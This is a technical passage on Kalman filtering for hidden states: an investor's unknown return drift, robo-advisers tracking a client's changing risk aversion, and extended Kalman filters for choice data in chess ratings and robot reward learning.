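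The split works because the investor can rewrite the price equation. Divide the innovation by the volatility and call the result $d\bar W = (dR - m\,dt)/\sigma$. Filtering theory shows that $\bar W$ is itself a Brownian motion for someone who sees only prices. Rearranging gives

$$dR = m\,dt + \sigma\,d\bar W$$

The returns are exactly the same as before, but the known $m$ has replaced the unknown $\mu$. In *Optimal Investment under Partial Information*, Björk, Davis and Landén first solve the problem with an observable return drift, then reuse the solution with $m$ in place of $\mu$. They need no assumption about how the return drift moves. But an investor can generally calculate $m$ exactly only in two special cases, the linear model here and a return drift that jumps between a finite number of values.

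The rewritten problem is easier than the original in one way. As Colaneri and colleagues point out, an investor who sees only prices faces a single source of randomness, $\bar W$, and can hedge it completely by trading the one risky asset, whereas an investor who could see $\mu$ would have only that asset to hedge two sources, $W$ and $B$.

How the estimate enters the portfolio depends on the investor's utility function. Suppose it is the logarithm of final wealth, the investor puts a share $s$ of that wealth into the asset, and the rest earns a risk-free rate $r_f$. The logarithm of wealth then grows at an average rate of

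$$r_f + s(\mu - r_f) - \tfrac{1}{2}s^2\sigma^2$$

Since $\mu$ enters linearly, the investor can take the expectation by replacing it with $m$. The best share is

$$s = \frac{m - r_f}{\sigma^2}$$

This is the rule for a known return drift, with the estimate in place of the true value. With $r_f$ at 2 percent and $m$ at 6 percent, the investor puts all their wealth into the asset. If $m$ rises to 7 percent, the investor borrows an amount equal to 25 percent of their wealth to buy more.

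The rule doesn't include the variance $P$, even though the estimate is typically off by 5.8 points. For an investor with logarithmic utility, the logarithm of final wealth is a sum of contributions from each short interval, so the investor can maximise them one by one and consider only the next interval. Over a short time $dt$, not knowing $\mu$ adds only $P\,dt^2$ to the variance of the return, which is much smaller than the $\sigma^2\,dt$ added by market noise.

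### Hedging against a change of mind

Other investors look further ahead. Power utility, $x^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$ for final wealth $x$, has an adjustable risk aversion $\gamma$, with logarithmic utility as the limiting case $\gamma = 1$. (The investor here knows $\gamma$; for someone else watching the investor trade, it could be the hidden state.) The best share then has two parts:

$$s = \frac{m - r_f}{\gamma\sigma^2} + \frac{P}{\sigma^2}\,h(t, m)$$

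The first part is the simple rule, scaled down by risk aversion. The second is a hedge against future changes in the estimate. The function $h$ describes how much the investor's prospects depend on $m$, and it falls to zero at the end of the investment period, when there are no future changes left to hedge against.

An unexpectedly high return makes the investor richer and raises $m$, so future opportunities look better. An unexpectedly low return does the opposite. An investor with $\gamma$ above 1 dislikes having wealth and prospects move together, so when the asset's expected return is above the risk-free rate, they hold less of it than under the simple rule. An investor with $\gamma$ below 1 holds more.

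In the running example, suppose $\gamma = 5$, $\bar\mu$ and $m$ are both 6 percent, and the horizon is long. An investor following the simple rule puts 20 percent of wealth in the asset, and the hedge reduces this to about 16 percent. If $W$ and $B$ are independent, an investor who could see $\mu$ would not need a hedge, because they would learn nothing about future returns from price movements.

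The effect is easiest to see when $\mu$ is an unknown constant, a case for which Lakner found explicit results in 1995. The best share is then

$$s = \frac{m - r_f}{\gamma\sigma^2 + (\gamma - 1)P(T - t)}$$

where $T - t$ is the time left. Now $P$ does matter, and it matters more the longer the horizon, because there is more time for the investor to learn that the estimate was wrong. With $P = 0.004$, $\gamma = 5$ and ten years to go, the share falls from 20 to 11 percent.

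Lakner extended this work in 1998 to a return drift that follows a linear random process, as in the model here. Brendle (2006) found explicit solutions for power utility and used them to calculate what information is worth to the investor. Björk and colleagues recover these results as special cases and call the extra term the "hedging demand for parameter risk".

### Expert opinions as extra measurements

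If prices measure the return drift poorly, investors can look for better measurements in company reports, ratings and analysts' forecasts. Gabih and colleagues call these expert opinions and model each one as a direct but noisy measurement of the drift, $Z = \mu + \text{noise}$, with noise variance $\Gamma$. The investor runs the continuous filter on prices between opinions and makes one discrete update when each new opinion arrives, with $\Gamma$ in place of $R$.

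In one of their examples, an analyst is 90 percent confident that the average return lies between 6 and 10 percent. They turn this into a measurement of 8 percent whose noise has a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. For the investor in the running example, the gain is 0.96, and the standard deviation of the estimate falls from 5.8 points to 1.2 in a single step. Because the return drift keeps moving, the standard deviation rises to 3.7 points after a year without another opinion.

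That assumes the analyst is as accurate as they claim, which is probably too optimistic. But a much less accurate expert would still help. If an expert's opinions typically miss by 6 points, a single opinion reduces the uncertainty from 5.8 points to about 4.2, while even unlimited price data only reduces it from 6.3 to 5.8.

The simulations in the 2023 paper show the same pattern with a much more volatile return drift, whose standard deviation is about 41 percentage points. Even then, the estimate from prices alone is "quite poor" and mostly stays near the long-run level. Ten expert opinions a year visibly improve it, although the noise in each opinion is greater than the investor's initial uncertainty. As the number of opinions of the same quality increases, the estimate converges to the true drift.

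That convergence depends on experts who are right on average and whose errors are independent. If all the analysts read the same reports and make the same mistake, the hundredth opinion adds very little. Gabih and colleagues mention this "groupthink" and say that the correlations are hard to calibrate. An investor who ignores the correlations will become far too confident. The assistant's weekly question to Nadia is the same kind of extra measurement, and it has the same weakness if her answers are consistently biased in her own favor.

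### What it is worth to know the return drift

For logarithmic utility, putting the best share back into the growth rate gives a simple answer. On average, an investor who knows only $m$ loses

$$\frac{P}{2\sigma^2}$$

of growth a year compared with one who sees $\mu$. In the example this is 4.1 percent a year. Without the filter, an investor who always used $\bar\mu$ would lose 5 percent. So watching prices is worth about 0.9 percentage points of growth a year, and being able to see the return drift would be worth more than four times as much again.

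These figures are larger than any real investor should expect, because they assume free and unlimited borrowing and short selling. The share held by the fully informed investor has a standard deviation of about 160 percent of wealth.

Colaneri and colleagues measure the value of information by the most an investor would pay for it, and they distinguish between learning the hidden state once, at the start, and observing it continuously. Their hidden state is the market price of risk, which is the return drift minus the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility. In the example, an investor with logarithmic utility who has long been following prices would pay at most 7.6 percent of their wealth for one exact observation of $\mu$. A single observation soon goes out of date, so it is worth about as much as two years of continuous observation.

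More risk-averse investors lose less from not knowing the rate of return. In the 2023 paper, Gabih and colleagues calculate how much money a fully informed investor would need to do as well as one who starts with 1 euro and less information. The amount is less than 1 euro, and it gets closer to 1 euro as risk aversion rises. *Asset-liability management with Epstein-Zin utility under stochastic interest rate* (2025) similarly reports that investors who ignore the filter and use the long-run mean lose less as their risk aversion rises. This makes sense because a cautious investor holds less of the asset, so an error in the estimate affects less money.

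More information doesn't improve every measure of performance, though. Colaneri and colleagues were surprised to find that the partially informed investor's strategy has a higher Sharpe ratio (the average excess return divided by its standard deviation) than the fully informed investor's. Both investors in their model maximise expected utility, which doesn't necessarily maximise the Sharpe ratio.

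### When expected utility becomes infinite

For some parameter values, the investor's average utility across all paths can become infinite over a long enough period, even though wealth is finite on every path. Maximizing average utility is then no longer a well-defined problem. This happens because the return drift is Gaussian, so it has no upper limit, and the investor borrows in proportion to the estimated drift. Wealth then grows at a rate that depends on the square of the estimate, and rare paths with a very high drift can produce enough wealth to make the average infinite. Kim and Omberg described this in 1996 and called the strategies that achieve infinite average utility nirvana strategies.

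Expected utility can be infinite only for investors who are less risk-averse than logarithmic utility implies ($\gamma < 1$). Power utility has an upper bound when $\gamma$ is above 1, and expected utility stays finite when $\gamma = 1$. In *Well Posedness of Utility Maximization Problems Under Partial Information*, Gabih, Kondakji and Wunderlich (2022) look for conditions that keep it finite when $\gamma$ is below 1. Their simulation parameters make the return drift fluctuate a lot. With these parameters and a fully observable drift, expected utility is finite at every horizon if $\gamma$ is at least about 0.64. Below that, it is finite only up to a critical horizon, which becomes shorter as $\gamma$ falls.

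In the running example, the border is at $\gamma = 0.5$. For an investor with $\gamma = 0.4$ who sees only prices, expected utility becomes infinite at a horizon of about 15 years. No real market offers infinite expected utility, and Kim and Omberg said that models which allow it don't properly reflect reality. The Gaussian assumption doesn't harm the estimate, but it can ruin a decision that depends on the estimate's extreme values.

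### Why the filter fits, and what it takes for granted

Despite the poor data, this problem is close to ideal for the Kalman-Bucy filter. The return is the hidden state plus noise, so the observation model is exactly linear. The investor can work out the size of the noise from the price path, so Björk and colleagues describe assuming that volatility is observable as "essentially without loss of generality". A small investor's orders also don't change the return drift, although a very large investor's might.

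Gabih and colleagues, like most of this literature, assume that the investor knows the motion model's parameters $\bar\mu$, $\kappa$ and $q$, but these are about as hard to estimate from prices as $\mu$ is. In the running example, an investor who estimates $\bar\mu$ by averaging a hundred years of returns will typically be wrong by 2.8 percentage points, even if the parameters stay constant throughout. The filter gives $\bar\mu$ a weight of 0.71, so $m$ is then off by 2 points on average, and an investor with logarithmic utility invests too much or too little in the asset by half their wealth. As with a wrong $Q$, the variance that the filter computes doesn't reflect this error.

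## Tracking an investor's changing risk aversion

So far the investor has known their own risk aversion, $\gamma$, and has had to estimate the return drift. A financial adviser has a view of the market but can't see how much risk the client wants to take. The hidden state is now this preference, which can change as the client gets older or their income rises or falls.

Robo-advisers, programs that manage savings automatically, mostly measure risk aversion with online questionnaires, which are not very reliable. *Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment that gave the same investors six standard questionnaires and found only low correlations between the results. The portfolio a client chooses is another source of evidence about their risk aversion.

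### An exact case for the Kalman filter

Under the simple rule, an investor holds the share $s = (m - r_f)/(\gamma\sigma^2)$ in stocks. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log s = \log\frac{m - r_f}{\sigma^2} - \log\gamma$$

If the adviser knows the first term on the right, the logarithm of the share is a linear function of the logarithm of risk aversion. The next step is derived from this rule and does not come from any of the robo-advising papers. Let the hidden state be $\log\gamma$ and the measurement be the logarithm of the risk aversion implied by the client's current share. The measurement is then the hidden state plus noise, as with Nadia's weekly answers. If $\log\gamma$ follows a Gaussian random walk and the client's errors in the log share are Gaussian and independent, the Kalman filter is exact. Working in logarithms also keeps $\gamma$ positive and treats changes proportionally, so a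 rise from 2 to 2.5 counts the same as a rise from 4 to 5.

Suppose the expected excess return is 5 percent and the volatility is 20 percent. A client with $\gamma = 2$ should hold $0.05/(2 \times 0.04)$, or 62.5 percent, in stocks. The client then reduces this to 50 percent, which implies a $\gamma$ of 2.5. The innovation is $\log 2.5 - \log 2 = 0.223$. With a gain of 0.3, the estimate of $\log\gamma$ rises by 0.067, so the estimate of $\gamma$ rises from 2 to about 2.14. An adviser using the new estimate would put 58 percent in stocks.

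A gain of 0.3 suits a client whose share is typically about 20 percent too high or too low, and whose risk aversion typically changes by about 7 percent between observations. The filter's 95 percent range for $\gamma$ then runs from about 1.7 to 2.7. A few portfolios can narrow the range this much because each share is a number, which gives more information than the yes or no of each of Nadia's purchases.

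The derivation works only if the client follows the simple rule with the adviser's numbers. A client whose $\gamma$ is still 2 but who now expects an excess return of 4 percent would also hold 50 percent, so *Robo-Advising* (2021) estimates expected returns and risk preference together. A client who hedges against future changes in their own estimates also departs from the rule. In the earlier example, such an investor with $\gamma = 5$ held 16 percent instead of 20, and an adviser using the simple rule would infer a $\gamma$ of about 6.25. Borrowing limits can also leave $\gamma$ undetermined. With the numbers above, a client who holds 100 percent in stocks and can't borrow could have any $\gamma$ up to 1.25.

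### Reports that follow the market

Instead of inferring risk aversion from portfolios, an adviser can keep asking. Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou (2019), in *Personalized Robo-Advising*, model an adviser who manages the client's money every month but consults the client only once every $\phi$ months. The client's true risk aversion is a product of three terms:

$$\gamma_n = \text{age}_n \times \text{personal}_n \times \text{cycle}_n$$

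The age term changes on a known schedule, usually upwards. The cycle term depends on whether the economy is growing or in recession, which the adviser can observe. Each month, with probability $p$, a shock multiplies the personal term, which the adviser can't see, by a random factor with an average of 1. Otherwise the personal term stays the same. Between consultations, the adviser updates the age and cycle terms and leaves the personal term at its last reported value.

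The reports themselves are biased. After bad returns the client feels pessimistic and overstates their risk aversion, and after good returns they understate it:

$$\text{reported } \gamma = \gamma_n \exp(-b\,\bar z)$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average monthly return since the last consultation minus the market's expected return, and $b$ ($\beta$ in the paper) measures how strongly returns sway the client. If $b = 4$, the true $\gamma$ is 2, and the market does 10 percentage points worse than expected in a month, a client who reports every month will report a $\gamma$ of 2.98. An adviser who believes this will cut the share in stocks from 62.5 to 42 percent. After a month 10 points better than expected, the client would report 1.34, so losses distort the report more than gains do.

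Waiting longer between reports makes the bias smaller. If the client reports every three months and the other two months go as expected, the average shortfall is only 3.3 points and the report is 2.29. But a longer wait also makes it more likely that a personal shock has made the last report obsolete.

To weigh these two errors, Capponi and colleagues define a measure of personalization. If $\hat\gamma_n$ is the adviser's figure, the measure is the expected value of

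$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{n=0}^{T-1}\left|\frac{1/\hat\gamma_n - 1/\gamma_n}{1/\gamma_n}\right|$$

over an investment period of $T$ months. Since the simple rule makes the share proportional to $1/\gamma$, this is roughly the average proportional error in the client's stock holding, and lower is better. They approximate it by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\left[\frac{b\sigma}{\sqrt\phi}(1-h) + h\sqrt{\frac{b^2\sigma^2}{\phi} + \sigma_\epsilon^2}\,\right], \qquad h = \frac{(\phi-1)p}{2}$$

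where $\sigma$ is the monthly volatility of the market and $\sigma_\epsilon$ sets the size of the personal shocks. The quantity $h$ is roughly the probability, averaged over the months between consultations, that a shock has occurred since the last report. The first term in the brackets is the error from the bias alone, and the second is the error when there has also been a shock.

When both the bias and the shocks exist, a single interval provably minimises this approximation. That interval gets longer as the client becomes more sensitive to returns or the market more volatile, and shorter as the shocks become larger or more frequent. The adviser should ask every month if reports are unbiased, and only once if there are no personal shocks.

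In their numerical example, $b = 4$, $p = 0.05$, $\sigma_\epsilon = 0.64$ and the annual volatility is 20 percent, or 5.8 percent a month. A shock arrives every 20 months on average, and it is large: one standard deviation up raises risk aversion by 55 percent, and one down cuts it by 57 percent. The formula then gives:

| Months between consultations | Approximate average error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.184 |
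| 2 | 0.140 |
| 3 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 0.124 |
| 5 | 0.126 |
| 6 | 0.130 |
| 12 | 0.180 |

The best interval between questions is about four months, but anything from three to five is nearly as good. Asking once a year is about as bad as asking every month. If the client is half as sensitive to returns, the best interval falls to two or three months, so an adviser needs at least a rough estimate of this sensitivity, $b$, to choose the interval.

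Some firms already discourage clients from changing their risk scores often. Capponi and colleagues quote the robo-adviser Wealthfront, which allowed one change a month and suggested that anyone who tried to make more than three in a year should find another manager.

### When errors follow events

The four-month compromise depends partly on how the adviser uses the reports. At each consultation it discards its old estimate of the personal term and adopts the new report, which amounts to a gain of 1. A Kalman filter could ask every month and discount each answer instead. With the same numbers and a stable economy, its gain would be about 0.47 and the mean squared error in $\log\gamma$ about 0.025, compared with about 0.047 for an adviser who resets every four months. (The personal shocks are rare jumps, not small Gaussian steps, so this is only the best linear estimate.)

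The filter does this well because market surprises in the model are independent from month to month, so the errors in monthly reports are also independent, as the filter requires. Real clients probably have longer memories. Suppose the client's mood depends on the past twelve months of returns. Two consecutive monthly reports then have eleven months in common, and the average of twelve reports has two thirds of the error variance of a single report, instead of the one twelfth it would have if the errors were independent. An adviser who assumes independence will compute a variance eight times too small, and will be confident in an estimate that mostly reflects last year's market.

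The filter also requires the observation noise to be independent of changes in the hidden state, and a recession can break this condition too. Share prices often fall as a recession begins, so the client's true risk aversion and the error in the report rise together. Capponi and colleagues leave this link out of their model, though they mention it as an extension. They also point out that the bias would be worse if clients chose when to get in touch, because they would tend to do so after extreme returns. Asking more clients doesn't solve the problem, since they have all seen the same crash.

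An adviser who knew $b$ could remove the bias completely by multiplying the report by $\exp(b\bar z)$, since the adviser also sees the returns. Capponi and colleagues suggest estimating $b$ from how self-directed investors change their portfolios after market moves. This is sensible, but it assumes that returns only distort what clients report. If losing money makes people want less risk, the correction will erase a genuine change in preference.

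In their own model, they assume that extra caution after a bad quarter is a bias, while extra caution in a recession is part of the client's true risk aversion. They then ask whether the adviser should follow even the true preference, because stocks tend to offer a better reward for risk in recessions, when clients want to hold fewer of them. In their ten-year simulations, an investor who always keeps 60 percent in stocks earns 6.1 percent a year on average, and one who cuts the share to 42 percent in recessions earns 5.3 percent. They recommend encouraging clients to keep a fixed mix. The higher return is a reason to show clients these figures, but it doesn't prove that a client who wants less risk in a recession is making a mistake.

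An adviser who expects a client's risk aversion to change should also adjust the portfolio in advance. If good returns make the client bolder, the portfolio will contain more stock after a rise and less after a fall, which makes the final outcome more variable. Capponi and colleagues show that the best strategy is therefore to hold less stock from the start. This adjustment resembles the investor's hedge against changes in an estimated return drift, but it hedges against changes in the client's risk aversion.

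### Learning from choices and scores

In Alsabah and colleagues' model, the adviser learns the investor's risk aversion from their choices instead of their reports. Every month, the adviser either picks a portfolio or asks the investor to pick one. The model sets the cost of asking at 0.08 percent of the account. On an average balance of 37,500 dollars, that is 30 dollars, or about what the median American household earns in an hour. Market volatility can be low, medium or high, and the investor has a separate risk aversion for each state. Possible values run from 2.2, at which the investor puts everything in stocks, to 8.3, at which they put a fifth in stocks.

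When the adviser asks, the investor chooses the best portfolio for their true risk aversion plus a random error, which averages zero and is at most 3 in either direction in the main simulations. The adviser infers this noisy value from the portfolio and adds it to a running average. After five answers in a given market state, it stops asking in that state.

Five answers leave a typical error of about 0.8. Under one of the paper's worst-case bounds, finding the right value to the nearest 0.1 with 95 percent certainty would take about 25,000 answers per market state. Much less precision is enough in practice, because a slightly wrong share does the investor little harm. Within two years, the simulated adviser does almost as well as one that knew the investor's risk aversion from the start. It also does better than an investor who chooses alone, even if choosing costs nothing, because averaging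 removes some of the investor's mistakes.

In this model, the investor's behaviour changes with the market, but the three underlying numbers stay fixed. A Kalman filter without process noise would compute the same running average. The adviser would not find out if the investor's risk aversion changed after the fifth answer.

In *PreFER*, Wang and Wong (2026) have the adviser recommend an investment and the client score it before knowing how it turns out. This takes less expertise than choosing a portfolio. They represent the client by a probability distribution over amounts to invest, which peaks at the ideal amount, and the adviser's current guess by another distribution of the same form. The score comes from rejection sampling, which draws candidates from one distribution and accepts each with a probability chosen so that the accepted ones follow another distribution. Wang and Wong interpret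 this acceptance probability as the client's satisfaction.

The score is 1 when the adviser's guess of the client's risk aversion is right, and it falls as the guess gets further from the true value in either direction. A score below 1 therefore fits two values of risk aversion, one above the guess and one below it. The client indicates which is correct by saying whether the recommendation was too conservative or too aggressive. If the feedback is perfectly accurate, one round identifies the client's risk aversion exactly.

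For inaccurate feedback, Wang and Wong assume independent errors with mean zero and compare using only the latest feedback with averaging all feedback so far. The average approaches the true value at a rate of $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ rounds. The latest feedback alone can come close sooner by chance, but the next round can be far off. In one simulated run, it scored 99.4 percent in the fourth round and 43.1 percent in the fifth, while the average rose from 90.6 to 97.6 percent. These results depend heavily on the errors being independent. If a falling market made the client call every recommendation too aggressive, averaging would converge to the wrong value.

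Wang and Wong say that risk preferences may evolve, but leave it to the client to notice. A client who wants a reassessment starts a new round of scoring, and until then the adviser keeps the old value, adjusting it only for market conditions. That would not help someone like Nadia, whose values change without her mentioning it. Of the three models, only the one by Capponi and colleagues includes random changes in the client's preference that the adviser has to track.

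### Evidence from real portfolios

None of the three groups tested its method on real clients. Their results come from proofs, calculations and simulations, in which the client behaves as the model assumes. Studies of real portfolios have so far been retrospective or have covered investment funds.

Capponi and Zhang (2020), in *Risk Preferences and Efficiency of Household Portfolios*, inferred risk aversion from the monthly stock holdings of 37,108 American households between 1991 and 1996. They found that risk aversion rises with age and with the VIX, an index of expected stock market volatility, which supports two of the three terms in the model of changing risk aversion. Most of the households held portfolios worse than a mix of the whole market and a risk-free asset, so the simple rule didn't apply directly, and Capponi and Zhang instead matched each portfolio to the nearest efficient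 mix and used the risk aversion implied by that mix.

Under this measure, bad diversification looks like a taste for risk. With the market figures used above, an investor who holds 62.5 percent in a broad market fund has an estimated risk aversion of 2. Another investor, whose few stocks offer the same expected return at twice the volatility, has an estimate of 1.03. Capponi and Zhang found that richer and more financially literate investors appear more risk-averse, which they attribute to better diversification. The estimate therefore partly measures skill, and it could rise because a client learned more about investing.

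Yu, Wang and Dong (2020), in *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization*, come closer to a running estimate. Each time they observe a portfolio, they look for a risk tolerance that is close to their previous estimate and whose optimal portfolio is close to the observed one. This resembles a filter's update, but they set the weight on new evidence by hand and reduce it over time, which is better suited to a constant preference than a changing one. When they applied the method to ten years of quarterly holdings from seven mutual funds, the funds' estimated risk tolerances were in roughly the same order as their betas, a standard measure of exposure to the market.

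Yu and colleagues also ran their method on nine portfolios managed by their own trading software from April 2019 to December 2020, each with a fixed target return of 10, 20 or 30 percent a year. As expected, higher targets generally led to higher estimates of risk tolerance. But around March 2020, when share prices crashed, three of the nine estimates swung wildly. Yu and colleagues suggest that the software may have reacted to the new market data, and that the swings may also have arisen partly because it could not bet against stocks. The targets had not changed, but someone who saw only the estimates would have concluded that three investors were rapidly changing their minds about risk.

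## Updating on choices instead of linear measurements

Suppose the assistant stops asking Nadia its weekly question and goes back to watching what she buys. Taking logarithms turned a client's share in stocks into a linear measurement, but nothing similar works for her purchases.

Two detergents cost the same, and A does $x$ units less environmental harm than B ($x = 1$ in the numerical examples). With $\beta = 1$, the logistic choice rule gives the probability that Nadia buys A:

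$$p(w) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-xw}}$$

A negative $w$ would mean that she prefers the more harmful product, perhaps because she thinks green detergents wash badly. The outcome $y$ is 1 if she buys A and 0 if she buys B. (A different $\beta$ would simply multiply $x$, since the choices depend on $\beta$ and $w$ only through their product.)

### Why a purchase is not a linear measurement

A purchase is $p(w)$ plus noise, where $p(w)$, the probability of a green purchase, is a nonlinear function of $w$. Raising $w$ from 0 to 1 raises this probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising $w$ from 3 to 4 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.98.

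The noise doesn't fit the filter's assumptions either. It takes only two values, $1 - p$ if Nadia buys A and $-p$ if she buys B, and its variance is $p(1-p)$. The variance is 0.25 at $w = 0$ and 0.045 at $w = 3$, so the assistant would have to know $w$ to know how noisy the measurement is.

Bayes' rule still works, but the result is no longer a bell curve. Suppose the assistant's belief about $w$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and Nadia buys A. The posterior is the bell curve multiplied by the S-shaped curve $p(w)$ and rescaled. The density at $w = -2$ falls to 24 percent of its prior value, and the density at $w = 2$ rises to 176 percent. A green purchase is never evidence against a higher weight, whereas a stated price of 2 euros is evidence against a weight of 5 as well as against a weight of $-1$.

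The posterior is easy to handle after one purchase. After ten purchases with different values of $x$, however, it is the original bell curve times ten different S-curves, and the assistant needs all ten to write it down. The recursion therefore loses its main advantage, a fixed amount of computation per step.

### The extended Kalman filter for choices

An extended Kalman filter replaces the curve with its tangent line at the current estimate. Let $m^-$ and $P^-$ be the predicted mean and variance, and let $p$ now stand for the predicted probability $p(m^-)$. The slope of a logistic curve is $p(1-p)$ times the slope of its argument, so near $m^-$

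$$p(w) \approx p + H(w - m^-), \qquad H = p(1-p)\,x$$

This is a linear measurement with coefficient $H$. For the observation noise, the filter uses the variance at the current estimate, $R = p(1-p)$. The usual Kalman formulas then give

$$K = \frac{P^-H}{H^2P^- + R}, \qquad m = m^- + K(y - p), \qquad P = (1 - KH)P^-$$

The innovation $y - p$ is the difference between what Nadia did and the probability that the assistant gave to it. Substituting $H$ and $R$ and simplifying gives a more convenient form:

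$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{1}{P^-} + p(1-p)\,x^2, \qquad m = m^- + P\,x\,(y - p)$$

In the example, $m^- = 0$, $P^- = 1$ and $x = 1$, so $p = 0.5$ and both $H$ and $R$ are 0.25. The gain is $0.25/0.3125 = 0.8$ and the innovation is 0.5. The estimate rises to 0.40, and the variance falls to 0.80. Numerical integration of the exact posterior gives a mean of 0.41 and a variance of 0.83, so the tangent-line approximation introduces very little error here.

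Now suppose the assistant is fairly sure that Nadia cares about the environment, with $m^- = 3$ and $P^- = 1$. It expects her to buy A with probability 0.95. If she does, the estimate rises by 0.05 and the mean of the exact posterior rises by 0.06. If she buys B, the estimate falls by 0.91 and the exact mean falls by 0.86.

The approximation gets worse when the assistant is less certain, because the tangent line then approximates a longer stretch of the curve. With $m^- = 3$ and $P^- = 4$, a purchase of B lowers the estimate by 3.23, to $-0.23$, while the exact mean is 0.60. An assistant using the extended Kalman filter would conclude from one odd purchase that Nadia probably prefers the more harmful product, which the evidence doesn't support.

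With several weights, $x$ becomes a list of feature differences, $P$ becomes a covariance matrix, and the formulas keep the same form. Each purchase reduces uncertainty only about the combination of weights that determined the choice.

Unlike with the linear filter, the assistant can't work out in advance how sure it will be, because the variance now depends on $p$. The value of $p$ depends on the estimate, which in turn depends on everything Nadia has bought.

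### Lopsided choices

The term $p(1-p)x^2$ is the precision that one purchase adds. It is largest when the two options are equally attractive, and it shrinks towards zero as one becomes the obvious choice. If Nadia would buy A almost regardless of the exact value of $w$, the assistant learns almost nothing about $w$ from seeing her buy A.

Each of her weekly answers, with $R = 1$, added a precision of 1. An even choice with $x = 1$ adds 0.25, so four such choices replace one answer. At $w = 3$, replacing one answer takes 22 purchases.

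This also makes tracking slower. Suppose Nadia's weight follows a random walk with $Q = 0.01$ a week, as before, and she makes one purchase a week. Putting the equivalent noise variance (4 or 22) into the steady-state formulas gives:

| Weekly observation | Memory in weeks | Typical error in euros |
|---|---|---|
| Stated price, $R = 1$ | 10 | 0.31 |
| Even choice | 20 | 0.44 |
| Lopsided choice, $w = 3$ | 47 | 0.68 |

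The last row is a little misleading, because the filter's speed depends on which way her weight changes. If it falls from 3 to 0, half of her purchases become surprises, and the first one lowers the estimate by about 0.44. If it rises from 3 to 6, the share of green purchases only goes from 95.3 to 99.8 percent. Even at the old weight, she would have about an 8 percent chance of going a whole year without buying B. The assistant can therefore notice the drop within weeks, but it could miss the doubling for a year or more.

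Missing the doubling of Nadia's weight from 3 to 6 does no harm while both detergents cost the same. It matters once the green one costs 4 euros more, because she would usually refuse to pay the extra at a weight of 3 but usually pay it at 6. A purchase at that higher price is also much more informative than her earlier ones at equal prices.

### Three uses

The oldest of these filters tracks the strength of chess players. It treats a game as a choice between two players whose strengths change over the years. *Parameter Estimation in Large Dynamic Paired Comparison Experiments* (Glickman, 1999) framed this as a state-space problem and gave an algorithm simple enough for tens of thousands of competitors, which became known as the Glicko system. As *Rating of players by Laplace approximation and dynamic modeling* (2023) describes it, the system assumes that strength stays constant within a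 rating period and follows a random walk between periods. The Kalman prediction step therefore adds a constant $c^2$ to the variance of each player's strength estimate before the next batch of games.

The older Elo system, which the international chess federation uses, keeps no variance for a player's rating. After each game, it adds to the rating a fixed multiple of the innovation, which is the actual result minus the predicted one. *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating* (Duffield, Power and Rimella, 2023) gives that multiple as 10, 20 or 40 points in chess, depending on the player's experience. A player with a multiple of 20 who beats an equally rated opponent gains 20 × (1 − 0.5) = 10 points.

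In the update derived above, the gain depends on how uncertain the player's rating is. If the opponent's strength is known exactly, a newcomer whose rating has a standard deviation of 300 points gains about 148 points from such a win, while an established player with a standard deviation of 50 gains about 7. Duffield and colleagues credit Ingram's 2021 work with formally linking Glicko to the extended Kalman filter.

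Nearly all rating systems also discard the correlations between errors in different players' ratings. These correlations arise because the result of a game depends only on the difference between the two players' strengths. With so many players, tracking them all would require an enormous covariance matrix.

Chess has one big advantage over shopping for tracking, because organisers tend to pair players of similar strength and many games are therefore close to even choices, while a shopper who has found a favourite product makes mostly lopsided choices.

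Losey and O'Malley started from a simpler learning rule for their robot arm. After a correction, that rule changes each feature's weight by a fixed learning rate times the difference in that feature between the corrected and original paths. They replaced the fixed rate with a Kalman gain, so the robot learns faster about features it is unsure of. To interpret a correction, the robot also needs a model of how the user plans a whole path.

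A correction can be uninformative in much the same way as a lopsided choice. If the laptop is far from the robot's path, small changes in the weights don't change the best path, so the slope is close to zero and the robot learns almost nothing about laptops from a correction. Losey and O'Malley let the robot choose the starting position or where the laptop is placed to avoid such cases.

They tested the method on simulated users who made biased corrections, moving only the worst point of the path. The simulations used an unscented Kalman filter, which passes a few chosen points through the curve instead of drawing a tangent. The robot with the filter learned faster than the one with the older rule, even when the older rule's learning rate was set to the average Kalman gain. The simulated users' true weights never changed, so this is evidence about learning a fixed preference despite biased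 corrections.

The most ambitious of the three, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026), replaces the weighted sum with a neural network in a method called PreferenceEKF. An annotator sees two short clips of a robot's behaviour and says which is better, and the network learns from these choices to score behaviour. The hidden state is the network's parameters, and the observation model is the logistic choice rule.

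Even Zhou and Biyik's small network, with two hidden layers of 64 units, has more than 4,000 parameters. A covariance matrix for all of them would have over 16 million entries. Zhou and Biyik therefore run the filter in a subspace of 200 dimensions, where the matrix has only 40,000 entries. To find the subspace, they train the network briefly on eight labelled comparisons, record how its parameters move, and keep the main directions of movement. Random directions work about as well if there are enough of them.

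Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated control tasks, including running robots, a hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. Each run allowed 60 further comparisons. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out comparisons significantly better than three of the four other methods and about as well as the fourth, a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which draws many random samples from the posterior. The Monte Carlo method took 780 minutes, while PreferenceEKF took 12. An ensemble of five separately trained networks took about five times as long as PreferenceEKF. PreferenceEKF is faster partly because it uses only the newest answer for each update, while the other methods retrain on all the data. When Zhou and Biyik cut the other methods' training to a similar budget, the ones based on gradient descent failed to learn.

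PreferenceEKF also had the lowest calibration error, meaning that its stated probabilities came closest to the actual frequencies. It was second on the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Those two results come from a single task with three random seeds. Robot policies trained on the different methods' reward models performed about equally well, even though some methods predicted the annotator's answers better.

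Most of the labels were synthetic. A program computed the true reward of both clips and drew its answer from the same logistic rule the filter assumes. It chose the worse clip roughly 5 to 15 percent of the time. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from real crowd workers, no method predicted them well. They suggest that workers with different preferences produced a posterior with several peaks, which a single bell curve can't represent. That is plausible, but real people may also not follow the logistic rule, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

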